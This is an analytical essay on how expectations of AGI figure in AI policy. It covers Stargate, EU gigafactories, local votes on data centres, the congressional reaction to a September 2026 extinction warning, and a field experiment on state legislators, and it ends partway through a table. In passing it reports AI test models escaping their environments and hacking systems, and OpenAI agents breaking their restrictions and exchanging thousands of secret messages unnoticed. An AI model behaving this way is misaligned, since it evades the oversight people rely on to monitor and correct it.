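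They were less reserved at the White House that day. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told President Trump that AGI was "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Altman said the project was "for AGI to get built here". Larry Ellison of Oracle, another partner, talked about health records and cancer vaccines instead. Trump stressed jobs and keeping the industry out of China, and he offered emergency declarations and easier rules for companies that generate their own electricity. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, so Trump mainly offered help with power and permits.

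Son also told Trump that the partners would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost the election. This was at least partly flattery, since PBS reported that the project dated from 2024 and that building had already begun. Ellison said that ten buildings were under way in Texas. Talk of AGI at the White House cannot have caused those buildings, but it may have made Trump keener to help with later sites. By October 2025 the partners said they were on course for the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, according to The Daily Reporter (2025).

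### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order of 24 November, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), justifies the programme by a "race for global technology dominance" and by what faster science could do for energy, security and productivity. It does not mention AGI. The Energy Department must list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and show within 270 days of the order that its computing platform works on at least one of them. Officials said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) that they wanted to double the productivity of American research.

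The order rests on a strong expectation about AI, because Trump wants agents on the platform to test hypotheses and automate research. Someone who defines AGI by its ability to do science could call this an AGI programme under another name. But the order supplies no new money. It makes the work subject to available appropriations, which leaves Congress to decide how much to spend.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

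At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen proposed a €20 billion fund of public and private money for gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission said the EU's share would come at first from existing programmes. Von der Leyen compared the plan to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and said that companies of every size should be able to develop very large models. In its *AI Continent* plan that April, the Commission argued that Europe needed up to five gigafactories to compete with other powers and avoid depending on them.

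The Commission's case rests mainly on sovereignty and growth, but the plan's remark that the next frontier models lead towards AGI matters more to its argument than the sentence about AGI does to the Stargate announcement. The EU was already paying for smaller "AI factories" around its supercomputers, which start-ups and university researchers could use for ordinary work. The Commission had to explain why Europe also needed sites with about four times as many chips, and it did so by pointing to what the next models would be able to do.

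In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, and that when policymakers believe it too, "the public pays for it". The first claim fits Stargate well, though private investors put up most of the money. These documents give less support to the second. Trump and the Commission relied mainly on rivalry with other countries and on expected gains for science and industry, and both could have made nearly the same case without AGI. However, officials write founding documents to persuade a wide audience, and an official who privately expects AGI might leave it out because it sounds like science fiction.

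### The votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Both counts are consistent with the industry losing everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

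*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates what voters did when it says that everywhere else they banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Several Ohio towns passed outright bans, but some of the Illinois questions described in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) were only advisory. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the new rule lets residents vote on large projects at one site (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

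| Place | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granville, Ohio | Ban data centres | More than 70% in favour | Trapnell; Ruddock |
| Joliet, Illinois | Should the council approve AI data centres? (advisory) | Nearly 80% against | Miller |
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Do you support future data centres? | 83% against | Miller |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require a public vote on projects above $450 million at a former car plant | 63% in favour | Schulz |
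| Harwood, North Dakota | Place limits on large industrial developments | About 75% against | Political Wire |

Campaigners mostly talked about problems that people could already see or expected soon. Trapnell reports that voters' worries included water, electricity, noise from cooling systems and land use. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also describes long-standing campaigns by Black environmental groups against air pollution, including from Elon Musk's xAI site in Memphis. A community organiser in Texas told Ruddock that rural people resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

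Many voters also objected to learning about projects late. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Schulz that voters were "tired of being cut out". According to Ballotpedia, a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings in Janesville, on the site of a closed General Motors plant. The plan had collapsed by November, so residents were voting for control over any later proposal. Business groups warned that the site needed $30 million of environmental cleanup and that the prospect of a referendum would drive investors away.

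Generous offers did not always win local approval. DeForest, a suburb of Madison, rejected a $12 billion project even though its developer had offered wider-ranging investments and protections than any before it, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026). Ruddock reports that a network that spent millions on the elections also achieved little. The network includes Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

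AGI hardly featured in these local arguments, but voters may still have been thinking about it. In a national poll that Miller mentions, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so we can't tell how many of these voters object to living near a noisy data centre and how many fear AI itself. Someone who expects AI to take her job, or who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, has a reason to oppose a data centre but may find it easier to talk to her neighbours about water.

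### Port Washington, Wisconsin

On 22 October 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage Data Centers announced Lighthouse, a $15 billion Stargate campus in Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee. Its four planned data centres would have close to a gigawatt of capacity, and the campus is due to open in 2028. The companies promised more than 4,000 construction jobs and more than 1,000 long-term ones in their announcement, which DigitalBridge (2025), an investor in Vantage, also published. According to Converge Digest's *Vantage, OpenAI, and Oracle Launch $15B+ Lighthouse Campus in Wisconsin* (2025), the companies also promised to match all of the campus's electricity with new zero-emission supply and to set aside 30% of that energy for the rest of the state.

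OpenAI's Peter Hoeschele said the Lighthouse data centre in Wisconsin would "create good jobs, advance zero-emission energy and boost the local economy", as quoted in w.media's *OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers announce Stargate data center site*. Nine months earlier, Altman had promoted Stargate to Trump as a way to get AGI built in America.

Vantage planned to recirculate cooling water in a closed loop, and the mayor, Ted Neitzke, said that the campus would use at most 10,000 gallons a day. Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group, estimated up to 54,000, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Wisconsin's latest data center battleground* (2025). An American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so the two estimates equal the use of roughly 30 and 180 homes. Even the higher estimate is modest for a city, but the gap gave residents a reason to distrust the official one. One resident,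 Anna Seidl, asked the developers to "show me on paper", according to TMJ4.

Opponents had a stronger case on air quality. Vantage wanted a permit for 45 back-up diesel generators, and *Generator permit latest front in data center fight* reports that speakers at a public hearing warned about diesel exhaust, which can cause cancer. Residents pointed out to Urban Milwaukee that the area already exceeded federal ozone limits. Back-up generators normally run only for tests and power cuts, so the harm depends on how many hours the permit allows. People along the routes of proposed power lines also objected. Neitzke backed a route that mostly follows existing lines, but a state commission makes the decision, according to FOX6 News' *Port Washington data center faces pushback over power line proposals*.

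The longest fight was over Port Washington's tax incremental district, an area where a local government uses the growth in property tax to pay for development instead of adding it to general revenue. Vantage pays about $175 million upfront for roads, pipes and other infrastructure, and the city repays it from the taxes on the campus. Great Lakes Neighbors United, a residents' group, sued. It said that repayments and interest would exceed $458 million over 18 years and that the project did not need a subsidy. The city answered that Vantage was the only taxpayer contributing and that the city would receive the extra revenue once the district closed. A judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*).

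The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the district. If Vantage would have built the campus anyway, the repayments are money that local government and schools would otherwise have received. If it would have built elsewhere, that revenue would not have existed. The infrastructure costs about 1% of the price of the campus, so it seems unlikely that the project depended on the arrangement. But another town with a similar site might have offered the same terms.

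In April 2026, about two-thirds of voters approved an ordinance that requires a referendum on any future district of $10 million or more. The ordinance came too late to affect Lighthouse. Business groups challenged it in court, and the city had doubts about its legality, but a judge upheld it on 19 October (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*).

In Port Washington, neither the developers nor their opponents seem to have argued much about AGI, though expectations of AGI may still have affected the city through the people who financed Stargate. The local debate differed from the White House launch, but less from the case for national budgets, since Trump and the Commission also made most of their case without AGI.

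### The case from existing demand

Many supporters of the building boom do not mention AGI. Reporting on the launch of Stargate for Fortune, Goldman (2025) described the project as a plan to power the "expected soaring use of AI". At the Delaware town hall, a defender of data centres said every home and business would need a large, power-hungry computer in the basement without them. Mahoney, who is sympathetic to the opponents, points out that social media, streaming and ChatGPT run on data centres. There is evidence that paying customers want AI in particular. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated coding has reduced revenue at some software companies, so AI is already replacing products that people used to buy.

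This explains much of the spending. Builders of a data centre that opens in 2028 have to forecast demand for that year, but the forecast can simply be that more people will pay for chatbots and coding tools. An investor who thinks AGI is a century away could accept it. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and Stargate's founders gave both as purposes, so contracts would be better evidence of the reasons for building than the buildings themselves. If customers had already agreed to pay for most of a site's capacity, existing demand would be enough to explain it. OpenAI's expectations would matter much more if it kept most of the capacity to train models that nobody had yet ordered.

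Strong demand also does not guarantee that the amount of building is right. The Congressional Research Service notes that investors put too much money into canals, railways and the early internet, although all three changed the economy. If investors have done the same with data centres, others will share the losses. Vantage carries much of the risk for infrastructure in Port Washington, because the city repays it from taxes the campus must generate. Electricity customers are more exposed, because they may keep paying for power lines and power stations that utilities built for data centres that never needed them.

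## The September 2026 extinction warnings and the US Congress

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He wrote that those who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most of what followed happened in public on known dates, so we can distinguish proposals the warning could have prompted from those members had already made.

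### Coxon's post and the replies

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to the AFP report *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (eNCA, 2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, meaning AI that does the research needed to make better AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

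These posts are mainly evidence of what AI developers believe. Coxon's sentence describes their views, and the replies confirm that some of them hold those views. The replies don't show how many do, because employees who agreed had more reason to reply than those who found the post overblown. It is too early to say whether the forecast will come true, and since Coxon wrote "could", a safe decade would not prove him wrong. He had some grounds for concern, because companies had lost control of models during tests that summer and failed to notice for days or longer. But those incidents fall far short of showing that everyone might die.

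On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry in an essay to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

### Calls for action

Most of the members who responded were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. One of the Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, asked for a special session of Congress on 9 September. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on 13 September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). The next day his Senate counterpart, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of the most advanced models, China's access to chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

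Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, a panel that Congress sets up for one subject. Many committees share responsibility for AI because it affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and they rarely act together. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately suggested the same idea to House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources said the idea had wide support, though some members worried that the panel would take over work from their own committees.

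On 16 September, 107 House Democrats, about half of the caucus, sent a letter asking the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, one of the letter's organisers, said that members had bills ready and lacked only the will to pass them.

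Lieu had introduced one of those bills with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who told the China committee in June 2025 that government should get out of innovators' way. The bill would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that lets a person turn off an AI system. AFP reports that it would require the makers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Such a switch only helps once somebody knows there is a reason to use it. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its AI agents had broken its restrictions in July.

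### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most drastic proposal came from Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. On 23 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence, and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one.

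People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built and work with the State Department on international agreements to ban it worldwide.

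Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

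Under the first definition, a machine that merely equals people counts as superintelligent. Most writers would call that machine AGI and reserve "superintelligence" for one that goes far beyond people. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call both missed this difference and described a ban on AI that exceeds human ability. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had already suggested that GPT-6 Astra might qualify as AGI, and a court that agreed with him could find that the ban covered a product already on sale. The sponsors probably don't intend this, since Casar spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs and said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

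The second definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can safely test whether a machine can overthrow a government. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. A regulator could test for these, but deception is a very broad category that includes bluffing at poker.

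Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. But Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of their worries, did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

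Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and he urged President Trump to discuss limits with Xi Jinping during that week's state visit.

### Refusals and doubts

Trump posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Eight days later he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred that members of Congress meet with AI executives. The only AI measure he planned to bring to the House floor that week was a narrow bill on data centres.

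Republicans controlled both chambers, so no broad AI bill could get a vote without their leaders. Some on the right disagreed with those leaders, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, who joined Sanders in urging the government to slow down. In *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, Oliphant (2026) called the pairing perhaps the strangest sight of the week. But Johnson, who decided what the House would vote on, also justified his choice with a forecast that China would pull ahead if America regulated in haste. The public argument was largely between forecasts of losing the race to China and forecasts of catastrophe, though Republican leaders had also preferred light regulation for other reasons long before Coxon's post.

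Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This member still supported a select committee, because it would spare the member's own staff from having to learn about AI in depth.

In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), journalists at the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are spending investors' money very fast, might want a slowdown for financial reasons rather than for safety. They also recommend using existing laws instead of panicking. Their suspicion is reasonable for Amodei and Altman, since a company short of money benefits if its rivals have to slow down too, but it fits Coxon badly because he gave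 up his shares.

### Before and after 8 September

Congress was working on AI before the September warnings. Jeffries set up a House Democratic commission on AI in December 2025, with Lieu as one of its chairs, as Zoe Lofgren's office announced in *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting AI data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026). By June Democrats were split over whether to seek compromises or sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

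On 10 August, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) asked Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They called the summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models a possible "canary in the coal mine", and wrote that Anthropic had taken months to notice. They also cited company heads' predictions of unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression, so the letter relied on forecasts as well as incidents.

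Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. The announcement included the ban, the pause, the new department and the 20-year sentence. Sanders's office justified these measures by citing the summer's incidents, including one in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra on the same day. Two other House members, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act that day. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

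The kill-switch bill also seems to be older than the warning. Roll Call's report links to an opinion article that Steinhauser published on 2 September, and the article's web address includes the words "kill switch act".

| Proposal | Before 8 September | From 8 to 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings with company heads | 19 House Democrats ask for them on 10 August | Johnson says he wants Congress to meet executives |
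| Kill switch | Public by 2 September | Lieu promotes it on television |
| Ban on superintelligence and a pause | Announced on 3 September with its main provisions | Sponsors unveil the bill, and employees of AI companies endorse it |
| Special session or cancelled recess | None reported | Luna asks for the first and 107 Democrats for the second |
| Classified briefing for all senators | None reported | Schumer demands one |
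| Select committee | Possibly Lieu's private proposal, which has no known date | Gallego proposes one publicly |

Coxon's warning therefore cannot have caused the ban, although the ban is the proposal that matches it most closely. A journalist who looked only at the dates of the post and the unveiling, which were 15 days apart, would easily conclude that the warning led to the ban.

The summer's incidents do not fully explain the ban either. Someone worried only about models escaping from tests could have asked for stronger test environments and prompt reports of any escape. Gottheimer and Lawler asked for something milder still. Sanders and Casar chose to ban a kind of machine that, as they describe it, nobody admits to having built. This makes sense only if they thought a company might build one. They probably took that expectation from the older catastrophe story, which the incidents made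 easier to believe.

### Attention, speech and decisions

The warning's clearest effect was to draw attention in Congress. Dozens of members of Congress spoke up between 8 and 11 September, before Amodei published his essay and before Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September. The escapes had been public for weeks, so they can't explain the timing. Astra is harder to rule out as a cause because it had come out only five days earlier. Still, Solender links the members' alarm directly to the posts by Coxon and his former colleagues.

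Public statements changed too. House Democrats' August letter on AI had 19 signatures, and their September letter had 107. Some of that increase has explanations other than the warnings. A broader group organised the second letter, party leaders pressed the same case the next day, and an election was seven weeks away. The letter also let Democrats attack Republicans for leaving Washington. When Jeffries made his case as the House left, he described an incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than a forecast.

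There is much less evidence about what members believed. The senior Democrat who spoke to Solender heard the warning, rejected it and still supported a select committee, so a vote for the committee would not show that a member feared extinction. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" because everyone, including the industry, wanted it. A member could hold that view without expecting a catastrophe.

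According to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), *The Washington Sun* found the leaked code of a program that a member of Jeffries's staff had built, largely with Anthropic's model Claude, to follow other Democrats' posts. A September memo that the program generated after Coxon's resignation recommended "hearings/oversight" of AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material. The memo is therefore poor evidence of his reasons, but it identifies a motive for caution that a researcher could ask about in interviews.

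Congress made no decision on the warnings in September. Johnson kept the recess, and Luna did not get her special session. The closest thing to a decision came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September, ten days after Coxon's post, to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The post may not have prompted the order, because the law already existed and Newsom was one of several possible presidential candidates hurrying to show voters that they took AI seriously. Dated drafts of the order would show whether his staff had begun work on it before 8 September.

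### After the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They take control on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). AI then became an issue as Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the Senate leadership. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for a plan from the first day, with outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He said only that senators "should consider" a select committee.

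Van Hollen responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of the two chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also proposes a joint committee, to address the danger of AI that automates AI research.

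Coxon's accusation centred on self-improving AI, so politicians' references to it are more specific evidence of his influence than general alarm is. The announcement of the Sanders–Casar bill on 3 September does not mention it. In November Hickenlooper suggested considering a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement", and Gallego proposed outlawing AI that trains itself, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). The senators may have taken the idea from Coxon, but they may equally have heard it from advisers or campaigners, since researchers have discussed self-improving machines for decades. Interviews with the senators' staff could settle the question.

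By early December Congress had not set up a select committee or passed any of these bills. AI bills, including ones on kill switches, were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). They will lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. On 1 December the outgoing Republican majority held an AI hearing titled "Innovation at Work", according to the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Democrats had other priorities as well. Several of the investigations that lawmakers announced in late November concerned NVIDIA and export controls, and on 3 December Hakeem Jeffries announced a task force on corruption, according to his office's *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE* (2026).

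The Sanders–Casar bill would face serious obstacles even in a Democratic Congress. Hickenlooper wrote that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Trump could veto the bill if it passed, and Democrats alone could not override him. A select committee would be much easier to create, because each chamber can set up its own without the president's signature.

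If one chamber does so in January, Coxon's warning will be only one of many possible causes. Van Hollen justified his plan partly by recent cyber disruptions and fears of AI hacking. Voters also gave members a reason to act. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans said that the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. The date of Lieu's private proposal would be useful evidence of the warning's influence. If he made it before 8 September, the warning did not give House Democrats the idea, though it may have won the idea more support.

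## A field experiment on 7,300 US state legislative offices

In September 2026, a resignation, a new model and an approaching election all affected Congress at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the response came from any one of them. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the message each office receives. The groups of offices then differ in other ways only by chance, so a large difference in their responses can be attributed to the messages.

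*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports a field experiment on US state legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct an AI policy lab at Purdue University, ran it in late 2021 to test whether stories get legislators' attention as effectively as expert information does. Expert information seemed likely to be more effective, because AI is technical and governments were setting up task forces and fellowships to learn about it.

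### The six emails

The Schiffs worked with a non-partisan AI think tank, which they describe as leading but do not name in their summaries of the study. Together they emailed the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that they held for legislators in December 2021.

Each email combined one of three kinds of content with one of two frames, for six versions in total. If the groups were equal in size, each version went to about 1,200 offices.

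| Content | Economic and geopolitical frame | Social and ethical frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China | A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams |
| Expert information | Facts about AI, with a fact sheet | Facts about AI, with a fact sheet |
| Control | Background on the think tank and a link to its website | Background on the think tank and a link to its website |

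One of the narrative emails presented AI as a race in which China was catching up with America. It did not mention AGI. Another told legislators about Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. Police arrested him in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. Unlike the story about China, which is partly a forecast, his describes something that had already happened.

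The researchers then recorded whether anyone in each office clicked on a link to the story, fact sheet or website, signed up for the webinar, or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to try many comparisons and publish only those that showed an effect.

### What the offices did

Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices that received a narrative and 28% higher among those that received expert information. That difference could be due to chance, so Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives were just as effective as expertise. The two frames were also equally effective. In their account for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff add that this was true regardless of political party.

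Both percentages are relative to the control group, and neither the abstract nor the London account gives the share of control offices that engaged, so readers can easily overestimate the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of control offices engaged. A third of the sample is about 2,430 offices, so roughly 122 would have responded to the control emails, 156 to expert information and 163 to a narrative. More than 90% of the offices in each group would not have engaged.

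A follow-up survey gives some idea of how hard it is to get a response from these offices. In December 2021, the same researchers and a colleague invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI policy, and 129 offices (about 2%) responded (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). Filling in a survey takes more effort than clicking on a link, so this rate can't be used in place of the missing figure.

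The control emails linked to an organisation's website, while the other emails linked to material about AI. A legislator with a mild interest in AI had more reason to click on the second kind of link, whatever the email said, so some of the 28% and 34% may come from offering something relevant to read. The comparison between narratives and expert information doesn't have this weakness, because both linked to material about AI.

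Legislatures with more capacity engaged much more with both stories and facts. Some states have full-time legislators with large staffs, while others have legislatures that meet for about a month a year. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more likely to engage. The researchers note that the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need outside information most and are the least likely to open it. But the experiment did not randomize capacity or past laws. States with well-staffed legislatures tend to be large and rich, and some have big technology industries, so capacity may not be the reason for the difference. Aides may also have done much of the clicking, in which case more staff would mean more clicks without any legislator being more interested.

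Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. In the first two, legislators opened a fact sheet significantly more often when the sender included a story about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. These results are compatible with those of the AI experiment, because the trials added a story to the facts, whereas the AI experiment compared stories with facts.

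### From a click to a vote

The experiment is strong evidence about attention, the second of the five steps from a story to a decision. It did not test the later steps. Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as "at least as persuasive as expert information", but they did not measure persuasion. An office might open a story about China because the legislator agreed with it, because an aide wanted something for a speech, or because it looked absurd.

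Later research on votes suggests that Republicans and Democrats could give an ethical message equal attention and still differ on an ethical bill. Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado and his colleagues examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and how legislators voted on them. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), he says that Democrats were more interested in adopting bills that protected consumers, for example by stopping an algorithm from rejecting job applicants because of their names. He found no clear party pattern on the other bills, which were mostly about economic development. Jacobson and colleagues, however, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy, including some regulation, and signs of growing division since 2022.

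Experiments can test legislators' positions on bills directly. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. Zelizer explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that the aim was to see how information about a bill changes a legislator's position. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with forecasts of AGI.

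The 2021 emails did not mention AGI either, as far as the researchers' descriptions show. Williams's arrest is a documented harm, and rivalry with China is a familiar theme that a legislator can accept without believing that machines will ever match people. Believing a forecast that AI will outperform humans within three years requires much more trust. Legislators might find such a forecast more interesting than either story, or they might delete the email as science fiction.

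The experiment also took place almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Many state legislators had probably never received an email about AI policy, and the stronger response in states without AI laws suggests that novelty helped. By 2026 legislators had used chatbots and heard from constituents about data centres. They might pay more attention to AI now, but one more email about it would stand out less. Even in August 2025, Parinandi thought governments were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" rather than as a possible cause of extinction or mass unemployment.

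### Who leads whom

Experiments cover only the messages that researchers send. To study the ordinary public debate, they can compare when different groups talk about a subject. The basic question is whether last week's public talk helps to predict this week's official talk. A simple version looks like this:

C<sub>t</sub> = a + b<sub>1</sub>C<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>C<sub>t−2</sub> + g<sub>1</sub>P<sub>t−1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>P<sub>t−2</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

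C<sub>t</sub> is the number of messages about AI from members of Congress in week t, P is the number from the public, and e is the error. The equation includes Congress's own past messages because politicians who talked about AI last week will often continue this week. The researcher estimates the equation with and without the P terms. If the P terms clearly improve the forecast, the public leads Congress in the limited sense that economists call Granger causality. The researcher then swaps C and P to test whether Congress also leads the public. Either group could lead the other without causing its messages, just as a weather forecast comes before rain and helps to predict it without causing it.

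Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied this approach to the years 2017 to 2019. He represented the public with 4.9 million Twitter (now X) messages that used the hashtag #AI, and the media with 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Members of Congress posted roughly 1.1 million messages in total. He found that 1,477 of these were about AI, and that fewer than half of the members had posted about AI at all.

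He sorted the messages into frames by keyword, and one message could count towards several. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" marked the innovation frame, "bias", "privacy" and "rights" the ethics frame, and "China", "arms race" and "Sputnik" the competition frame. To check the method, he classified 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional messages by hand. The keywords were seldom wrong when they placed a public message in the ethics frame, but they missed 30% of the public messages that belonged there.

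His best-known results come from a simpler calculation that compares the public and Congress within the same week. The table shows how much Congress's messages changed in a week when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual, which is a busy but not extraordinary week. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong.

| Subject of the messages | Extra messages from Congress | Increase over the usual number | p-value |
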